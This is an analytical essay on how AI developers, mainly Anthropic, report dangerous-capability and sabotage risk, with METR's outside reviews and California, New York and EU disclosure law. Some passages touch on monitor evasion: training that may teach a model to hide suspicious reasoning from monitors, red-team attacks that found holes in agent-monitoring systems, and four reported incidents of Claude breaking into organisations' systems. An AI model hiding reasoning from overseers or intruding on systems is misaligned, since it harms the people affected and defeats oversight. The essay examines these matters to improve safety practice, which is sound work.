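Medical researchers now use a public registry to declare a trial's primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication.

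Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If researchers had still been free to choose their main result afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), close to the earlier rate. The exact number depends on how many of the twelve also succeeded on their primary outcome.

This is good evidence that choosing outcomes afterwards can produce false successes, but it does not show that registration caused the whole fall. The registered trials were all later trials, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials in each group compared the treatment with a placebo. But approvals of new heart drugs were declining from about 1998, so the later treatments may have been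 less promising. And 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so some may have registered when the work was well under way.

Some psychology journals go further and publish registered reports, which they review and accept before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* compares 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of this gap could arise because researchers choose this format for ideas they doubt. The format also stops journals from rejecting studies because of disappointing results, and a company's private plan would not do that. Evidence on registering a plan without this early review is mixed.

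The convenient result for a company testing a model for dangerous abilities is usually that the model fails, whereas in medicine and psychology it is usually a positive result. If fixed rules make convenient results less common in AI, as they do in those fields, they should lead companies to report more crossed thresholds.

### Plans that nobody follows

A plan does little good if the authors depart from it without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked early psychology papers that had earned a journal's badge for registering their plans. They had to exclude 11 of 38 plans because the final version was hard to identify or lacked basic details. Of the 27 studies they could check, two followed the plan and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 had at least one departure that was not fully disclosed, most often in the statistical analysis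 or the rules for excluding data. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* later found that four papers (28% of the sample) followed their plans or disclosed every change.

Some departures from a registered plan are harmless or improve a study. One team in Claesen and colleagues' sample had planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and reported the error. But many researchers worry about admitting departures. In a survey published as *Registered report*, about 45% of researchers who had never registered a plan feared that departing from one could make their study less credible, and about 17% of those with experience had encountered this problem.

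An AI company could make it easier to be honest by publishing a short log of changes to its testing plan. Each entry would give the date, the reason, and whether staff had already seen results. If they had, the report should give the verdict under both the old rule and the new one, so that readers can see whether the change made the model look safer.

### Rules for a model that passes everything

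Fixed rules are hardest to keep when tests become too easy. Anthropic used to treat failure on a set of automated research tasks as evidence that a model could not greatly speed up AI research. Mythos Preview reached the level Anthropic equates with eight hours of expert work on every task, and the 40-hour level on two-thirds of them. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer showed that the model was unable to speed up research that much, and relied mainly on its experience using the model at work. It admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to explain to outsiders.

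When Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy in February, it said that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

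In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, thezvi argued that if a model passes all the tests for a property, the company should either presume that the model has it or find better tests. This is a little too simple, because a test can help rule out an ability without being able to show that it is present. But a company can decide in advance how to respond to a pass, for example by applying stricter safeguards until the model fails a harder test that the company has already named. Anthropic says it has taken a precautionary approach of this kind in ambiguous cases. The rule would restrict some safe models, but it would still work when a test became too easy, and it would give the company a reason to build the harder test.

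### What would change the verdict?

A report should state which results would have led to a different conclusion. The phrase "consistent with" is a warning sign that it hasn't. Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of scaffolding improvements. Anthropic called the results consistent with the model being unable to replace such a researcher. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi objected that the company should have asked whether they were inconsistent with the model being able to. The objection is right, because a split result like this one fits either conclusion fairly well.

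A new measure of progress in the same system card shows why the timing matters. Anthropic combined many benchmark scores into one index and compared its recent rate of improvement with its earlier rate. If progress had not accelerated, Anthropic would have taken that as good evidence that AI was not speeding up its research. But progress had accelerated, by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 depending on where Anthropic split the trend. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling, including interviews in which staff attributed the gains to human research.

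The explanation may well be correct, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all three ways of splitting the trend. But it introduced the measure and explained the result in the same document, and it could not publish the details behind its most direct evidence. If it had written down beforehand what would count as acceleration caused by AI, readers would have more reason to accept the explanation.

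A statement of what would make a company reconsider its conclusion should describe something that could realistically happen. A company that promises to reconsider only if its model builds a weapon unaided has promised almost nothing. In its first review of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, METR asked Anthropic to describe the abilities that sabotage would require, ideally as testable claims. METR dropped this complaint after Anthropic revised the report.

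Naming a test in advance also lets developers train the model to pass it. METR therefore recommends keeping some tests of a model's behaviour off-limits while developers are improving the model. The company can publish its rule for interpreting those tests without showing the tests to the training team.

### Writing down the assumptions

Even a well-planned test supports a safety claim only under certain assumptions. According to Barnett and Thiergart, many safety arguments rely on the assumptions that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it, and that testers will see milder warning signs before a dangerous ability develops. The second assumption can fail if the warning signs and the dangerous ability both appear between one round of tests and the next. They could also appear at the same moment, for instance if a better way of using the model improves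 both.

Writing assumptions down lets readers and colleagues notice missing ones. Anthropic's sabotage report listed the claims that had to hold for its verdict to cover similar future models. METR thought the list was missing the assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. If that were false, Anthropic's case that Claude was unlikely to sabotage research at another AI developer would be much weaker.

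Authors need to justify some assumptions as well as state them. In its February case about automated research, Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, assuming that a model unable to automate AI research would probably be unable to automate those fields either. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted Anthropic to explain its reasoning. Anthropic could support the assumption by comparing AI with human experts in several fields, or by running controlled trials of how much AI helps people in each one.

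Small doubts about assumptions add up. If an argument depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. If one of them is false, the conclusion could still be right, but the argument would no longer support it.

Long lists of assumptions can become boilerplate that nobody reads or checks. The authors should mark the assumptions that would change the verdict if false, and name someone to check each one. If Anthropic's February report had listed "our biological weapons filters run on every platform" as an assumption, someone might have discovered sooner that they did not.

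### Likelihood, strength of evidence and false precision

Two teams can give the same probability based on very different evidence. Suppose each puts the chance that its model has crossed a threshold at 10%. Team A has run hundreds of trials and expects another month of testing to leave its estimate between 8% and 12%. Team B has two days of results. It thinks there is a one in five chance that another month would raise its estimate to 40%, and that otherwise the estimate would fall to 2.5%. The probability-weighted average of those outcomes is 10%, so Team B's estimate is reasonable, but Team B has much more to gain from delaying a release to do more tests.

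A report can keep probability separate from the strength of the evidence by giving them in different sentences, as US intelligence rules require. Anthropic did something similar for Mythos Preview. It kept its overall assessment of the risk from automated research much the same but reported "a moderate decrease in our level of confidence" that the danger did not yet apply. This is more informative than repeating the earlier assessment, but readers would have learned more if Anthropic had said how confident it was before and after.

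The usual objection to numbers is that they give false precision. This objection is serious for rare catastrophes, because nobody can count past cases, and "2.3%" looks like a measurement even if it is a guess. Journalists may also repeat the number without its caveats, as many did with the 72% success rate of Mythos's attacks on Firefox.

Authors who can't justify a precise probability should publish a range. They can write down their estimates separately, then repeat the exercise a few weeks later. If the estimates vary between 1% and 10%, the report should give that range. Calling the risk "very low" would be no more honest, because it would hide that the estimates differ by a factor of ten. Readers of climate reports also understood words for risk better when numbers appeared beside them, although many still misread the words.

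Releasing a model without restrictions makes sense only if the chance that it is dangerous is below some cut-off, such as 5%. A company that does this is implicitly judging that the chance is below the cut-off, even if its report gives no number. Staff who are unwilling to state that judgement should not approve the release. If they cannot estimate the chance even roughly, they should say so in the report, and the company should choose safeguards that would be adequate if the chance were high.

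### Asking staff without steering them

As tests become too easy, companies rely more on the opinions of their own staff, so the wording of surveys matters more. METR made several recommendations after examining the Opus 4.6 survey, in which the lowest available answer covered every chance below 50%:

- Add an option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than a 1% chance, or let people enter any percentage.
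- Use neutral wording that doesn't hint at the expected answer.
- Ask more people, and report what access they had to the model and for how long.

Even if Anthropic had chosen the original survey's sixteen participants at random and all of them had said no, the 95% upper bound on the share of all staff who would say yes would be about 17%. With 50 participants, it would be 5.8%.

Any follow-up should treat all participants equally. The company could send the same clarifying question to everyone, or to a random half, and publish the answers from before and after the follow-up. It should also count missing answers separately.

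Anthropic improved on some of this with Mythos Preview by publishing the answers of all 18 participants without trying to clarify them first. It added that it suspected the worrying numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had the last time. But that time Anthropic had questioned only the people with worrying answers, so the earlier fall is poor evidence of what would happen if it questioned everyone.

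Good wording and a larger sample can't fix an error all the staff share, such as misjudging how much AI helps them. METR suggests also tracking measures that could give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of the company's algorithms and its spending on research.

### Reviewers whose job is to find fault

Authors find it hard to see the weak points in their own argument, so a company can ask other staff to look for them in a draft. Anthropic does this, and the private material METR received for its review of the sabotage report included a draft of an internal "Alignment Stress-Testing" review.

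Research on group decisions suggests that groups tend to decide better when someone has the job of criticising the plan. But a person who truly disagrees usually helps more than an assigned devil's advocate, perhaps because colleagues discount objections they know are a performance. A company should therefore choose reviewers who already doubt the report's conclusion, give them the raw results, and protect them from managers who want to launch on time.

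A company can check how well its reviewers work. METR recommends deliberately testing several of Anthropic's review processes, such as its monitoring of Claude's coding work, to see what they miss. A company could test its report reviewers in the same way, by planting ten errors in a draft and counting how many they catch. It could also estimate the number of errors without planting any, by comparing what two reviewers find independently. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The two have found 16 between them, so about four probably remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because both reviewers tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

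Fault-finding fails if the authors accept an objection and then ignore it. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi complained that the August report conceded versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. A correct objection can be too small to matter, but the authors should say how much each accepted objection changed their estimate, even if not at all, and why. The reviewers should also record their own probability before seeing the authors' response, so that any remaining disagreement is visible.

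### One paragraph, rewritten

This invented paragraph about Model A contains many of the faults that these measures should prevent:

> Model A performs below novice level at laboratory troubleshooting. Extensive testing found no evidence that it can help anyone make a biological weapon. A survey of our experts confirmed this. The results are consistent with our assessment of the previous model. Our safeguards remove any remaining danger. We are therefore highly confident that the risk is very low.

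The table rewrites it one sentence at a time, using invented results.

| Original | Fault | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| "Model A performs below novice level at laboratory troubleshooting." | Hides a narrow margin and the lack of a fixed rule | "Model A answered 28 of 50 questions correctly. Under the rule we set before testing, only 23 or fewer would have ruled out expert-level skill, so this test does not rule it out." |
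| "Extensive testing found no evidence that it can help anyone make a biological weapon." | Treats a small test as proof of absence | "With safeguards off, the model failed all 20 attempts to plan a laboratory procedure. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 14%. Our testers had three days, and an attacker could take longer." |
| "A survey of our experts confirmed this." | Hides disagreement and a missing answer | "We asked 12 staff biologists for the chance that the model could give a novice meaningful help. Nine said 10% or less, two said between 20% and 40%, and one did not answer." |
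| "The results are consistent with our assessment of the previous model." | Uses a phrase that would fit almost any result | "The previous model answered 22 of the same 50 questions correctly. Model A may be more capable, though a gap of six could be chance." |
| "Our safeguards remove any remaining danger." | Exaggerates, and leaves out an assumption | "Our filter blocked 188 of 200 dangerous test requests. It protects the public only if it runs on every platform, which we check weekly." |
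| "We are therefore highly confident that the risk is very low." | Gives no number, mixes likelihood with strength of evidence, and does not say what would change the verdict | "We put the chance that Model A could give a novice meaningful help without safeguards at about 10%. Our separate estimates ranged from 3% to 30%. The evidence is weak. If the model succeeds in any of the 100 further attempts we have planned, we will treat it as having this ability." |

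The new paragraph is several times as long, so many readers will see only a summary. That summary can still be short: "We think there is about a 10% chance that Model A could meaningfully help a novice if its safeguards failed. The evidence for this estimate is weak."

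## What do outside reviewers and legal duties add?

Outside reviewers, unlike the staff who look for faults in a draft report, don't work for the company that wrote it, but they usually see only what the company agrees to show them. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026, and each time it disclosed what it had seen and how much control Anthropic had over the review. Companies can't opt out of legal duties, some of which apply to the wording of a safety claim as well as to its publication.

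### What METR saw, and what Anthropic could remove

The first review began in August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR two drafts of its pilot sabotage report, one complete and one without the passages it planned to withhold from the public. Anthropic (2025) said it withheld text that could help people misuse AI, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. METR also received a draft critique by Anthropic's staff, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that the model had not crossed a threshold.

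A reviewer can't search a company's files for everything that might matter. METR therefore sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its score on a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model could be. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which would let anyone who knew an answer was wrong say so.

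In its first answer to the checklist, Anthropic said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but by publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the checklist. One interview is a weak check because, if one in ten suitable employees knew of something that contradicted the answers, a single random interview would have a 10% chance of reaching such a person, while ten interviews would have a 65% chance.

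The later reviews varied a great deal in how much METR saw.

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over publication | Effect on the published review |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Complete draft, internal evidence, checklist answers, one staff interview | Could check the review for confidential information | None |
| March 2026 | Complete draft, an internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
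| May 2026 | The survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups, other private evidence | Could redact or veto | None |
| 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Could redact or veto | Minor changes to wording and method |
| 5 November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information | METR describes the redactions that mattered to its conclusions |

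Anthropic had the right to check METR's reviews because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement. For the two reviews from spring 2026, Anthropic could also block publication, which METR said was because the process was still a pilot. If a company could veto reviews that nobody knew about, the public would see only the ones the company liked. But Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This makes a veto much less useful for hiding criticism, because readers would notice if the review never appeared.

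Anthropic did not veto the May review, even though the review found the company's evidence inadequate. That is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to accept public criticism, but it can't show whether METR would have written more freely if Anthropic had no veto.

METR had wanted companies to be able to redact its reviews but not veto them, and it seems to have achieved this by November 2026. Under the approach to risk assessment that it published on 14 October, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing text. METR's statement of terms for the November review mentions no veto. Anthropic could still veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, published six days after the new approach, because METR had taken on that work earlier.

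A reviewer's right to say that a finding depends on hidden evidence is valuable even if the evidence stays hidden. A reader who knows that METR's estimate rests on redacted data can treat the estimate as a well-informed organisation's opinion rather than a result anyone can check.

### Redactions and omissions

Anthropic asked METR to judge both the arguments in its report and the redactions. METR looked at how much text Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

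The sabotage report for Opus 4.6 had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of these passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR accepted all five, though it noted that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions. Without METR's review, readers could only guess whether a redaction hid a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

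This check doesn't cover information that Anthropic never put in the report. Such an omission can mislead readers more than a redaction because they can't see that anything is missing. METR learned various things from private correspondence and did not assess whether Anthropic should have included them. The February report on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

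### Why METR published two reviews of one report

METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report covered only the final version. An earlier draft of the review had listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor. A footnote disclosed the earlier counts, so readers could see that Anthropic had addressed many of METR's objections, but not everything that had been wrong.

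METR (2026) avoided this problem by reviewing the original and revised sabotage reports separately and including an appendix that explains the differences. The company gets credit for its corrections, and readers can still see how well supported the original claim was when the company made it.

METR wrote its updated May review before Anthropic had made the expected changes. It reported no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, assuming Anthropic would correct its count of the survey answers. Someone who read only the updated review could easily think the presentation had been sound from the start. METR's advice to use the original makes this misunderstanding less likely, and METR promised to publish another review if the public version differed in a way that affected its opinions.

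### What a review can change

Outside reviewers can correct errors like the miscounted answer in the Opus 4.6 staff survey. METR proposed a more accurate sentence, which said that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. It expected Anthropic to revise its report accordingly.

METR's larger objections to the survey and the argument had less effect than this small correction. Because METR agreed that the risk was very low, Anthropic had little reason to change its headline. A company can truthfully announce that its reviewer agreed with its verdict without mentioning that the reviewer found the published evidence inadequate.

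Preparing for an outside review can itself reveal problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the fourth case of Claude breaking into a real organisation's systems. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

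METR did not find the missing transcripts itself, and Anthropic might eventually have found them without METR. But staff who have to assemble a complete set of records for someone else have a practical reason to check that nothing is missing. A reviewer who receives only a finished report does not give them that reason.

Outsiders can also test safeguards directly. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published that result in March 2026. In October it published the result of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found several new vulnerabilities. If a risk report's finding of low risk depends on monitoring, this kind of test is better evidence than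 a reviewer's opinion of how the company describes its monitoring.

### What a review leaves out

METR reviewed only parts of Anthropic's reports. It did not review the February risk report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and said it lacked the relevant expertise. METR's agreement about automated research therefore gave readers no assurance about the biological weapons filters that Anthropic later found had been off. But a reader who had heard that "METR reviewed the risk report" could easily have thought it did.

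Timing also limits what outside reviews can do. METR published its reviews of the Opus 4.6 reports in March and May 2026, after Anthropic had released the model, so they could not have influenced the release. The May review did not cover Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The November review covered models that existed on 15 July, almost four months earlier. Reviews this late can correct the public record and improve the next report, but a company that wants outside advice on a release has to ask for it sooner.

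The delay also changed the evidence, since METR's agreement rested partly on months of public use without credible reports of dangerous automation. METR was right to use everything it knew, but this evidence exists only because Anthropic had already taken the risk of releasing the model. If the model had been dangerous, those months of use could have led to disaster. A review is a fair test of the company's original confidence only if the reviewer also says what it would have concluded on the release date. METR came close to doing this in May by also judging the report's evidence on its own.

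Anthropic also chose its reviewer. Suppose five competent organisations would put the chance of a serious problem at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%. If the company picks one at random, readers will see an estimate of 6% on average. If it picks the one it expects to be most relaxed, they will see 1%, even though that organisation gives its honest opinion. There is no sign that Anthropic picked METR because it would be lenient, and METR's criticisms suggest the opposite. But a less scrupulous company could follow the same procedure and get a much friendlier review.

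METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR can't assess most leading models properly without this access. Even an unpaid reviewer has a reason to avoid offending a company it depends on for access. METR lists 15 evaluations since 2023. Twelve covered models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and METR describes all of these as partnerships. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download.

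Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access. An outside organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Wider access therefore depends partly on good security at the reviewer.

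### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers should let outside evaluators work inside their companies instead of waiting for a finished report. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

An embedded evaluator could prevent some of the drift that METR could only describe afterwards. An evaluator present when Anthropic surveyed its staff about Opus 4.6 could have objected to the leading wording before anyone answered, and asked why the company was following up with only five people. The evaluator could also have recorded what the company expected from each test before the results came in.

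It is hard to tell how much difference the pledges have made so far. METR's most thorough assessment of Anthropic ran from August to October, so it began before Amodei's essay appeared. METR pointed out in its 20 October review that it did not have the access described in Anthropic's later announcement about independent evaluators. The exercise in which outsiders attacked OpenAI's monitoring system looks like embedding, but METR had done much the same at Anthropic six months before the pledges. Better evidence would be a list of who is embedded at each company, what they can see, and whether they can publish without permission.

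METR has proposed that evaluators doing such work analyse a company's internal incidents and ask whether training might be hiding signs of worse behaviour. They would also investigate whether AI agents inside the company could cause serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's progress. An outsider can't answer these questions from a system card, because they concern what is happening inside the company.

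Embedding also has a drawback, because an evaluator who spends months with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions and will probably find it harder to criticise them. Companies could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators and letting someone else choose them. As long as embedding is voluntary, though, the company can end the arrangement. In its August report, Anthropic listed redaction and the review of risk reports among the parts of its safety policy that it had changed since the previous report. A company with the power to make such changes could also use it to weaken the rules for its reviewers.

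### Which laws reach the wording?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The summaries must cover how much they used outside evaluators, but a company can comply by reporting that it used none.

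SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

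| Rules | When they apply | Main reporting duty | Do they reach the wording of a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Yes, if a statement about catastrophic risk is materially false or misleading |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state | Yes, through penalties for false statements |
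| EU Code of Practice | The EU's power to fine developers began in August 2026 | Send regulators a detailed report on each covered model | Partly, by requiring reasons for the conclusion |

The ban on misleading statements is broader than a ban on lies, because a literally true sentence can mislead. But much of the drift in AI safety reports would probably fall outside it. Anthropic miscounted a survey answer, but METR still agreed with the conclusion, so it would be difficult to show that the error was material. Anthropic's letter to Congress concerned break-ins that fell far short of a catastrophe, and a court might decide that the letter was not about catastrophic risk. The phrase "very low" is even harder to challenge because it has no agreed meaning, so nobody can prove it false.

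The exception for reasonable statements could also help keep a report's confidence in line with its evidence, because a company that wants to rely on the exception will need records showing what its staff knew and why they chose a particular conclusion. A dated testing plan, a list of assumptions and a note of internal disagreements would all help with both.

SB 53 also lets a company redact information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full text for five years. California therefore requires some of the disclosure about redactions that METR had to negotiate, but it does not require the company to show the redacted text to an independent reviewer.

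New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach. It will require companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and an office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires more detailed reasoning than the American laws do. A company that signs must explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The last requirement addresses one of the most common gaps in published reports, which rarely state what would change their conclusions.

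Signatories must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. They must send the evaluators' reports to the AI Office. The code requires appropriate access for evaluators but doesn't specify what that means in practice, so a company and its evaluator could interpret it quite differently. Because regulators get the full report and the public gets at most a summary, the code may do more to correct the regulators' confidence than the public's.

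Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. A legal duty like this would remove one weakness of METR's reviews, which a company can avoid by declining to cooperate. But if the company hires the auditor, it can still look for a lenient one. The scope of the audit also matters, because an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy can give a clean report to a company whose policy is vague. Companies often promise only that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and such a promise is almost impossible to break.

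The rules in New York and Illinois have not taken effect, so nobody can have enforced them yet. California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the European Commission can fine developers that breach the AI Act or give it misleading information. Both would find it much easier to prove that a company failed to publish a document than to prove that its wording misled people.

State laws may not last in their present form. thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. thezvi thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, but would have replaced so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. If Congress passes a similar bill, the ban on misleading statements could disappear unless the federal law includes its own.

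### Would liability make companies say less?

SB 53's fines are small enough to make it less likely that lawyers will respond by cutting reports to the legal minimum or attaching a caveat to every sentence, which is the main objection to punishing misleading statements. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, and a company counts as a large developer only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a single maximum fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity or an investor lawsuit could cost far more, and companies already face those risks without SB 53.

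A legal minimum for disclosure also limits how much a company can leave out. Information that it publishes voluntarily is at greater risk of being left out. Zvi welcomed the amount of new and sometimes alarming information in Anthropic's August risk report, much of which the company did not have to disclose. Every extra page gives a hostile lawyer more statements to challenge. A rule that punishes misleading statements but requires little disclosure would therefore favour a company that publishes 14 pages over one that publishes 200.

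Some evidence suggests that companies keep their legal promises narrow. Calvin criticised Anthropic for creating a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. He called the framework weaker and said it contains no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. If he is right, Anthropic has done what the objection predicts: it has kept its more ambitious commitments in a document it can change more freely and promised less in the one meant for legal compliance. However, Calvin is a critic of the company, and separating legal duties from voluntary goals can make both clearer.

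Excessive hedging would make reports less useful even if every hedge were true. Suppose a company has released 20 models, two of which are dangerous. If it writes "we cannot rule out serious harm" about four of them, including the two dangerous ones, a model with that warning has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If the company writes it about all 20, the chance is 10%, which is what the reader would have assumed without the report.

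Hedging doesn't always protect the company, however. If its tests have already shown a dangerous ability, writing that it "cannot rule out" the ability could be misleading. The ban on misleading statements covers understatement as well as false confidence, so an honest company is usually safest when its wording matches its evidence.

Liability can also encourage disclosure, because companies that sell shares can be sued if they leave important information out of a prospectus. During its share sale, Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, a more direct warning than the previous day's system card gave. The two documents covered different things, though, so liability may not explain the difference.

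A prospectus is also a poor model for a safety report because companies rarely get sued for warning investors too much, so they have an incentive to list every risk they can think of. thezvi remarked that Anthropic's filing "repeats a lot". A long list of possible dangers protects the company, but readers can't tell from it which ones are likely.

The objection is therefore strongest against laws that punish bad wording without requiring much content. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring companies to publish the basic facts behind each verdict, such as the number of trials, the rule for interpreting them and the range of staff estimates. They could also protect companies from penalties for honest numerical estimates that turn out to be wrong, as long as the companies recorded their reasons. Without that protection, a cautious lawyer will prefer "very low" to "between 1% and 10%",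 because only the second can be shown to be wrong.
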